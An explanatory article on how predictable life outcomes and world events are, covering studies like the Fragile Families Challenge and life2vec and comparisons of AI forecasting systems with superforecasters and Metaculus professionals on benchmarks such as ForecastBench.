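An R² of 0.05 is even less impressive when expressed as a Brier score. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, about 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Predicting a 6% chance of eviction for every family would give a Brier score of about 0.056, and a model with an R² of 0.05 would improve this only to about 0.054.

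Weak methods probably don't explain the poor predictions, at least with these data. The teams used very different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Averaging the predictions barely improved accuracy. Every team predicted poorly for the same families, often those where the child had unusually high or low grades.

### What the interviews found

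Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the forecast. They also split the expected error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

X is what the survey recorded about a child, Y is the child's grade average, and f(X) is the forecast. The first term on the right is how much grades vary among children who look identical in the data. The second, called learning error, is how far the forecast is from those children's average.

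Lundberg and colleagues call the first term irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for someone limited to those data. Their interviews suggest that it has several sources, and an oracle could do something about some of them:

- **Events after the survey.** Bella had a happy childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term in the basement playing video games. His average was 1.75, against a forecast of 3.15, and it recovered once his mother made him come back upstairs.
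- **Things the survey didn't ask about.** An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Lola's average was 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04.
- **Answers that were too coarse.** Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Her average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71.

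A longer questionnaire could have recorded the neighbour and the fights, but not the basement, since that happened years later. Bella's case is less clear, because a system with her father's medical records might have detected some risk, though it probably could not have predicted when he would die.

Asking more questions would reduce the error caused by missing information, but it could also increase the learning error by giving the model more to estimate. With 1,000 variables, a model that considers each one and every pair has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the Challenge supplied data on about 2,100 families. Data on more families would reduce the learning error but not the error caused by missing information.

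The interviews help explain how the prediction error could arise, but they can't show how much each source contributes to it. People can nearly always find a reason for a bad year afterwards, and another child with the same bad luck might have done fine. The main interviewer didn't know the forecast or the actual grades, which helps a little.

### Larger datasets and language models

Six outcomes are a small sample, and the organisers might have picked hard ones. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. These results are preliminary and come from half of the sample, and the models were standard ones like those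 the Challenge teams used.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. All of these change slowly or follow closely from earlier values. Predictions of height based only on the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the best model. Outcomes that combined several survey answers were also somewhat easier to predict than single answers, probably because some of the noise cancels out.

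The best-known claim that lives are more predictable than this comes from Denmark. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) turned people's jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital diagnoses into sequences of events, then trained a model called life2vec on these sequences, much as language models are trained on sentences. The records covered 2008 to 2015, and one task was to predict which people, all in their mid-fifties or younger, would die in the following four years.

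The life2vec paper says that accurate individual predictions "are indeed possible". Life2vec scored 0.41 on a kind of correlation where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the best alternative. That is real progress on a hard task, but "accurate" is a generous description. Squaring a correlation gives a rough equivalent of R², and 0.41 squared is about 0.17, slightly less than the Challenge's best result for school grades. The deaths that the model rated least likely included two accidents and a heart attack.

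A Dutch competition, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), has since compared this approach with simpler ones. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey of about 1,400 people, and a smaller group later used government records on about 6 million. The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and is usually right when it predicts one.

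A standard method that combines many decision trees scored 0.59 with the government records. A version of life2vec and a large language model, both trained further on these records, each scored 0.57. The best survey model scored 0.76, partly because more people in the survey had children, but it also made smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people. A simple model using only survey answers about whether people intended to have a child scored 0.64.

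Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest possible score by simulating the luck involved in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. Even a forecaster who knew everything else would score only 0.86 to 0.94 out of 1 on the survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best survey model scored 0.76. The gap between that and the ceiling could come from missing data, weak methods or other kinds of luck, such as whether a couple splits up. Adding people beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains, so simply enlarging the records would not close the gap.

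*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model predicted life events better than a standard method. The model had 24 billion parameters and was trained on written life histories of about 65,000 people from a German survey. Given part of a history, it named the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the standard method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%.

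The improvement in timing is large. But the test is to predict which recorded event comes next, and some answers are nearly automatic, since the end of military service almost always follows its start. A model can do well on this test and still fail to predict who will lose a job within two years. This result and the Dutch one suggest that language models can extract somewhat more from a life history, but that much of what decides a person's next few years isn't in the history.

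### Popper's argument about knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show without any data that history is unpredictable. His target, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), was the belief that history follows laws that reveal where it is heading. The core of the argument has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
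3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to deny over a century, since vaccines, fertiliser and nuclear weapons changed the last one so much. Over a few months it often doesn't matter. For example, a discovery made in November is unlikely to change how many people die of flu by May.

Popper supported the second premise by arguing that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it has them. Anyone who could state next year's theory in full today would already have it, so it would be this year's theory. The same applies to a whole society. An oracle much more capable than people could escape part of the argument by privately working out what they will discover in ten years. But if it told them, they would have the discovery now, and the forecast would be wrong about the date.

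A forecaster can estimate the date or likelihood of a discovery without knowing its content. Suppose ten laboratories are each testing a vaccine and one candidate in ten usually works. If their chances are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which vaccine will work or why. Similarly, a person who can't prove the Riemann hypothesis can still give a probability that someone will publish a proof before 2035. Forecasting a discovery requires making it only when the forecast is detailed enough to contain the discovery.

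Popper's conclusion is too strong, because it follows only for events that depend on the content of future knowledge. Popper accepted that economists and others could make conditional predictions. His argument hardly applies to forecasts of next year's births or next month's election result, but it matters a great deal for questions such as what people will do for a living in 2100. A forecaster who correctly estimated the probability of "some major invention" by then would still know very little about its effects.

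### Why competition removes predictability

Prices, by contrast, are hard to predict because people profit from predicting them. If everybody knew that a share rose every year on 2 January, traders would buy it on 1 January and the price would rise then. Others would buy on 31 December to get in ahead of them, and the pattern would disappear. This resembles a self-defeating forecast, except that nobody has to publish it, since the forecaster's own trades move the price.

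The same process shrinks a forecaster's advantage as others catch up. Suppose a share costs $100 and an oracle correctly predicts that it will soon be worth $110. Every 1,000 shares that funds buy push the price up by $1, and everyone pays the final price. If each fund buys the amount that earns it the most, given what the others buy, the result depends on how many have the forecast:

| Funds with the forecast | Price after they buy | Gain for each fund |
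|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105.00 | $25,000 |
| 9 | $109.00 | $1,000 |
| 99 | $109.90 | $10 |

The forecast is equally good in every row. With 99 funds, it is worth almost nothing to each fund, but anyone can infer most of it from the market price for free. This is why a market price is hard to beat, and why an oracle that failed to beat one might still forecast well.

Competition can't remove every pattern from market prices. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already contained all information, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering any, so people would stop gathering it. Some pricing mistakes must remain for traders to recover the cost of their research. A cheap AI forecaster lowers that cost, so the remaining mistakes should get smaller as more traders use one.

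Opponents who watch each other learn to counter predictable behaviour. If a footballer always shoots penalties to the left, goalkeepers will soon dive that way, and if an army always attacks at dawn, the enemy will be ready. Flu viruses and reservoirs don't respond strategically to forecasts, so forecasters can keep using a pattern in hospital admissions for years.

### Stable rates and single events

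Some social questions ask about a rate that changes slowly, and others turn on one event that could easily have gone differently:

| Mostly a stable rate | Mostly one contingent event |
|---|---|
| How many children will people in the Netherlands have next year? | Will this couple have a child next year? |
| What share of a bank's 10,000 loans will default? | Will the bank's largest borrower default this month? |
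| How many songs will sell a million copies this year? | Which unknown band will have the biggest hit? |
| How many governments worldwide will fall this year? | Will this government fall over Thursday's vote? |

Rates are easier to predict than individual outcomes because individual luck mostly cancels out. If 10,000 adults each have a 15% chance of having a child, the expected number is 1,500 and the typical deviation is only about 36, even if nobody can tell who the parents will be. This works only if the outcomes are fairly independent. A recession can push thousands of borrowers into default together, and a forecast of a bank's overall default rate then depends on predicting the recession.

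A question about a single event still has a base rate. If two governments in a hundred fall in a typical month, 2% is a reasonable starting estimate for any one government. A forecaster who learns that the coalition has lost its majority can raise that estimate a lot. But if the government's survival depends on one member of parliament who hasn't decided how to vote, there may be little more to learn before the vote.

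Some elections are much easier to predict than others. When one party leads by 20 points a week beforehand, an oracle can rely largely on past rates, since leads that large rarely vanish in a week. When the lead is half a point, a scandal or heavy rain in one city might decide the result. An oracle that gives the leading party a 52% chance of winning in that case may be giving the best forecast available, even if it disappoints the person who asked.

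## How accurately people and AI systems forecast today

Most people who comment on politics for a living are bad at predicting it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 of them over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He usually described three possible futures, such as an economy that speeds up, slows down or carries on as before, and asked how likely each one was. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gives all three the same chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

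Some people forecast much better than others. From 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament for the American intelligence agencies. Each year the researchers picked roughly the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and had them work in teams. As a group, the superforecasters stayed ahead in later years, so their success wasn't just luck. The company Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, grew out of the project.

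Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. Statisticians call this ability discrimination, which differs from calibration. Someone who gives 60% to every event that later happens and 40% to every event that doesn't has perfect discrimination, but is badly calibrated because the 60% events happen every time.

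Whether AI forecasts "as well as humans" depends a lot on which humans it is compared with. Language models passed the general public some time ago. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), by the forecasting tournament website Metaculus, reports that the median member of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd by October 2025 on ForecastBench, a widely used test of AI forecasters. People still disagree about how AI compares with superforecasters and others with top records.

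### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model with a program around it, which developers call a scaffold or harness. The scaffold leads the model through a long piece of research, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One of the best systems comes from a company called Cassi, whose method Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds described in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* in January 2026. Suppose that someone asks such a system in January whether the health office's report of 1 May will record more than 200 flu deaths. It would work roughly like this:

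1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones, such as how many deaths the office has recorded so far and how many came after January in earlier winters. It also writes search queries.
2. The program runs the searches and discards pages that are old or irrelevant.
3. Several models read what is left, and each gives its reasons and a probability. Say they answer 55%, 62% and 70%.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and settles on a final figure, perhaps 62%. (Many other systems just take the median.)
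5. If the question comes from a prediction market and the final figure is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

The review of market prices improved Cassi's Brier score by almost 0.01, but it obviously can't help with a question that has no market.

Good systems can be much simpler. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search, a search of posts on X and a way to run Python code, then averaged eight forecasts. In January this system tied with Cassi's for second place on ForecastBench. Metaculus runs basic bots that run a search, answer the same prompt five times and combine the answers. In the prompt, Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview and reminds it that the world usually changes slowly. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one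 way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes.

Averaging helps because different forecasts are wrong in different ways. If each forecast's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors of different forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, averaging four forecasts removes 30% of the error variance, and averaging a million would remove only 40%. Developers therefore look for models that make different mistakes. The best open-source bot in a recent Metaculus tournament included Grok partly because Grok's errors had a low correlation with those of other models.

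Many systems also correct their final probabilities. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p into a new one, q, with

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

where the developer chooses a and b to fit past results. If a bot has been too timid, a might be 1.3 and b zero, which turns 62% into 65% and 90% into 95%. Metaculus found that this improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Cassi doesn't do it, because it thinks current models are already well calibrated.

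Another common trick is to forbid bots from giving extreme probabilities. Metaculus scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Going from 95% to 99% gains about 4 points if the event happens and loses about 161 if it doesn't, so it raises the average score only if such forecasts are wrong less than one time in 40. A bot that sometimes misreads questions or relies on old news stories can easily be wrong more often than that.

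Search seems to matter more than these adjustments. When the developers of AIA Forecaster switched off its search in a live test, its Brier score became 3.6 times as high. A bot's choice of search company makes little difference, although successful bots tend to use more than one.

Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In a tournament in autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat basic bots by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. This advantage is recent. In mid-2025, one of Metaculus's basic bots came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173.

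### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, and nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices or ACLED's records of political violence. The other half are market questions from sites where people bet or forecast, such as Polymarket.

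Superforecasters took part only once, in 2024, and today's AI systems answer entirely different questions. Comparing their plain Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier ones, so the Institute subtracts a measure of difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, this is the market's own Brier score on the day the forecasts were due:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

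The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, and a negative figure means they beat the market. A system that scored 0.080 on questions where the market scored 0.070 would have a better plain score than the superforecasters but a worse adjusted score, +0.010. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute has to estimate their difficulty statistically.

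In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median (the middle forecast on each question). Cassi's system was the best of these, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

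Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means roughly that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results don't prove equal accuracy, because a test with too few questions will also miss a real difference. The Institute says the results fit parity better than they fit a lead for AI.

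Parity came early. In January the superforecasters still led by 0.017, about a year's progress at the usual rate, and Bastani and colleagues estimated that the gap would close in November. People had expected a longer wait. In a survey that the Institute published in February, the median superforecaster thought that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. (Beating the benchmark is a higher standard than parity, so those forecasts haven't failed yet.)

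The human score is the weakest part of the comparison. It comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast on a single date, 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, compared with 521 dataset questions, but each type of question makes up half of the overall score. With so few market questions, the superforecasters' true advantage over the market could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the measured 0.0173.

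Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the Institute, adds that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in, and the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials found that teams do better than individuals. This is a good objection to the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters as clients would hire them, but a weaker objection to the claim that it has caught up with what a capable individual could do in one sitting in 2024.

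The human score is also out of date because people now use AI. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December, so the parity claim still depends on the 2024 forecasts.

### Whether the models copy the market

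On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that an older model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and complains that nobody has investigated whether today's leading systems do more than repeat the market.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an unreviewed post by a pseudonymous writer, investigated this using 423,396 resolved forecasts. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores into an index on which higher is better:

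index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

where C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions, about 0.077 in August 2026. Since this formula is public, anyone can work out the index that a forecaster would get by copying the price:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copied the price they saw | 70.9 |
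| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |
| Anyone who always answered 50% | 50.0 |

ForecastBench's own models do barely better than always answering 50% when they can't see the market price. They also have no web search, so they are much weaker than a full AI forecaster. Seeing the price improves their forecasts enormously, but they would do better still if they submitted it unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no higher than they would by copying the price.

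Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison is a little unfair to the entries because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price they were given. Even an entry that exactly copied the older price would tend to do worse than the market.

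This supports Good Judgment's suspicion about most entries, but probably not about the best one. Someone who copied the newest possible price would have an adjusted score of zero, and Cassi's system has −0.0220. Its result could still be luck. Dominus gives it a p-value of 0.004 without the correction, on the grounds that the Institute had singled out Cassi in advance. But the Institute did so because Cassi topped the same leaderboard, so this isn't an independent test.

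The superforecasters saw the prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their lead over the market is also significant only without the correction. So on this half of the benchmark, the evidence for parity comes from comparing two forecasters who started from the same good estimate and may each have improved it slightly. On about half of the market questions, the price was already within five points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for either to improve on it.

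Index figures from different months are also not comparable. The superforecasters' figure fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The newer questions were harder for the market, which raised C and lowered everyone's index.

Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied on market prices. Good Judgment reports that the superforecasters beat both. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was only 0.0064 better than the market's. A few rate decisions can't show whether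 such confidence is skill, and Good Judgment chose which ones to describe.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus handles the copying problem better because it hides the human forecasts from the bots. It picks Pro Forecasters, or Pros, from the people with the best records on its site. In each season of its FutureEval tournament series, a team of ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots forecast the same questions. One question was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026, and another was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

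The score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. A score of −20 is what the bots would get if they gave the outcome 41% and the Pros gave it 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
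| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval follows from the published p-value, assuming Metaculus used the same kind of test as in spring. The earlier figures come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

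The bots showed no clear improvement for the first four seasons, and in mid-2025 the Pros' lead was far too large to be luck (p = 0.00001, according to Metaculus). By the following spring, the gap had almost disappeared. The Pros beat the bots that summer, as Wilson's headline says, but if the teams were equally good, luck alone would usually produce a bigger gap (p = 0.935). The interval is wide enough that either team might be six points better. The small change since spring could easily be luck too (p = 0.784).

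In spring, each Pro had three days for a question and could read the other Pros' forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half. The Pros' arrangement is closer to how superforecasters normally work than ForecastBench's single date in 2024, so Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone mostly doesn't apply here. However, Metaculus's software rejects the worst numerical forecasts, which spares bots some very large penalties for careless errors.

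In spring, the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on the others, although the two groups shared only 99 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the averages were close.

Individual Pros still have an advantage over individual bots. Nine out of ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four out of ten did in summer. These rankings are noisy, because with so many competitors a few will always be lucky. The Pro and bot teams could still tie even if individual Pros rank higher, since combining bots removes some of their individual mistakes. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowers a team's score, and a team of all 274 bots in summer scored −12.08.

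Good Judgment's July reply relied on Metaculus's statement that the Pros had led in every quarter "by a large margin". That was a fair summary of the tournaments up to mid-2025, but the spring results, published in September, made it out of date. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models with a standard prompt would pass the Pros by mid-2027. The projection did not cover specialised bots, which have nearly passed the Pros already.

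### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest in which bots and people answer the same questions, such as how much a barrel of oil will cost. Other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, who told the Hindustan Times he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

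A win in the Cup is weaker evidence than the series against the Pros. The Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander notes that any such contest involves a lot of luck. The entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best human forecasters. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and Preseen's AI had come third.

A place in the full ranking is a poor measure of forecasting skill, because many entrants answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's basic bots came 33rd among 1,130 people, and also 33rd among the 54 of them who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

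De Neufville's report that AIs held five of the top ten places on 20 August is more informative, since a single lucky bot couldn't produce that result. The five probably share some luck, though, because many bots use the same underlying models and read the same news. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

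ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Cup all use ordinary questions about what will happen, so their results may overstate how well AI answers questions about policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition meant. The experts behind that test expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

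### Tests on events that have already happened

Several earlier claims that AI had matched the best humans came from tests on past events. These tests are convenient because developers don't have to wait for the answers and can run the same bot repeatedly without it remembering its previous attempts, but the answers may leak into the test.

Suppose a tester asks a model in December 2026 who will win an election in March 2026, and tells it to imagine it is still February. The model may have read the result in its training data, and instructions to ignore what it knows don't work well. One experiment that Metaculus cites measured a 52% difference in Brier score between pretending not to know and actually not knowing. A web search can also reveal the result if a news page from February links to a later story, or if the search engine has the wrong date for a page.

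Even the choice of test questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues (2025) warn about this and other kinds of leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. For example, if a test uses only questions that have resolved by 2026, and one of them is "Will the president resign before 2030?", the answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't resolve until 2030.

Small leaks matter because the leads claimed for AI systems over human forecasters are small. AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. If leaks had given the system perfect scores on 2.7% of the questions, they would account for the whole difference. The share of questions with a leak could be higher than 1.65%, because a forecaster reads many search results for each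 question, although not every leak gives the answer away. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, where leaks weren't possible, but said this was too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

Phan and colleagues had claimed an even smaller lead in 2024. On 177 past Metaculus questions, their model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. They applied Platt scaling to the model's forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Another researcher then tried different questions and didn't get the same result.

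Leakage is a good reason to distrust these older claims, but it can't explain the results from 2026, because the events in ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Cup hadn't happened when the bots made their forecasts. Tests on past events are still useful for developing a bot, and several systems that did well in them have also done well in live tournaments.

### Who sells forecasts, and what trading profits show

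Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Good Judgment, Mantic, FutureSearch and Preseen (where de Neufville works) sell forecasts, while xAI and Google sell the models themselves. Metaculus runs the tournaments but also hires out its human Pro Forecasters. It had little to gain from reporting that bots had nearly caught up with them, which makes its latest results more believable. The Forecasting Research Institute seems to have the least at stake, although dramatic results draw attention to its benchmark.

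Good Judgment also says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its work for clients. It admits that the sample is small, and it hasn't shown the forecasts. The objections about the 2024 baseline and the market prices are stronger, because anyone can check them.

Trading profits look like the most convincing evidence, because a trader has to beat the market price, which few entries on ForecastBench do. Besides the Preseen developer with the $1.94 million, Alexander met a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio that was supposed to be unaffected by rises and falls in the whole market. Alexander believes such claims but admits this one could be luck.

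The main problem is selection. Someone who starts with $35 and makes fair bets until they have either $1.94 million or nothing has about a one in 55,000 chance of succeeding. If 100,000 people tried this, about two would succeed on average without any skill. Far fewer have probably tried, so the developer may well have had a real edge. But the profit alone can't show how large that edge was, and outsiders don't know how many other accounts lost their money.

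Even an accurate and complete record of profits would reflect more than forecasting skill. A trader can make money by reacting to news a minute before everyone else, which takes speed more than foresight. Traders can also choose their bets, so a bot that is worse than the market on most questions can make a profit if it recognises the few on which it is better, whereas a benchmark scores it on all of them.

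Profit also depends on the size of the bets. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on football matches during the World Cup. It reports that 68% of them would have ended up with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities, and that in 24% of the bets, the agent went against the outcome its own reasoning favoured. An agent that bets this way can forecast well and still lose money, so losses are as hard to interpret as profits. A list of every forecast, with the market price at the time, would be much better evidence, but none of the traders seems to have published one.

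## Long horizons, rare events and the room left for improvement

The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months, and the ForecastBench questions that have resolved also skew towards the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. People would most like to ask an oracle about things much further off, such as whether a new technology will put millions out of work or whether there will be a nuclear war. Accuracy is hardest to show on these questions because few of them have resolved. A forecaster also has to wait years to learn from a mistake, and by then the world may have changed so much that the lesson no longer applies. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but the Hindustan Times adds that competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this.

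### How many questions a rare event needs

Suppose that one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a long list of disasters, another gives 3%, and 1% is right. An insurer would care a lot about a threefold exaggeration, but it takes a long time to show up. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the first forecaster very slightly, by 0.99 to 0.97. Each one that does happen favours the second by 3 to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging, the evidence for the first forecaster grows with each question by

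0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.03) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.97) = 0.0092

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, which is about 3.0. If the two start level, it therefore takes about 325 questions before the expected evidence favours the better forecaster by 20 to 1. The same exaggeration is much easier to catch when events are common:

| True chance | What the worse forecaster says | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
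|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 9 |
| 1% | 3% | 325 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 3,300 |

Even 325 questions may not be enough, because the result depends on a handful of disasters. If three disasters happen, the odds are 26 to 1 in favor of the better forecaster. If six or more happen, which has a chance of about 11%, the evidence favors the worse forecaster. The questions also have to be independent, and a pandemic that reaches fifty countries is closer to one event than to fifty. A tournament that found 13 independent questions a year would need 25 years to reach 325.

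### A forecast for 2040

Some Silicon Valley philanthropists recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI how likely the American rate of these infections was to halve by 2040. It gave 7% and cited 212 sources. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

FutureSearch's reasons were sensible. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine work have failed. The project's own estimate is that it will need at least five to seven years before it can sell anything, and people would then have to keep using something like a nasal spray against a mild illness. The agreement between the three forecasts is mildly reassuring, but they could easily share a blind spot. FutureSearch describes the target as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration",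 and it is harder to forecast whether that acceleration will happen than to answer the original question about colds.

Nobody can score the 7% forecast for years, and scoring may be impossible even in 2040 because the United States doesn't routinely count colds. Even a clear finding that the rate hadn't halved would favour a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 7% by only 1.06 to 1.

Without a track record, users have little basis for judging a forecast except whether they like it. Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. People in his movement are putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected the forecasters the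 first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

### What old forecasts can teach

One can look up what people predicted long ago instead of waiting for new forecasts to resolve. Muehlhauser (2019) did this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants. He looked for forecasts with horizons of at least ten years and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them.

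Many long-range forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". A 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000 was precise enough, but the two sources researchers found for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether being right half the time was a good result. There was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so getting easy predictions right looks like skill. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran even the best-known forecasting exercises never went back to check the predictions, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

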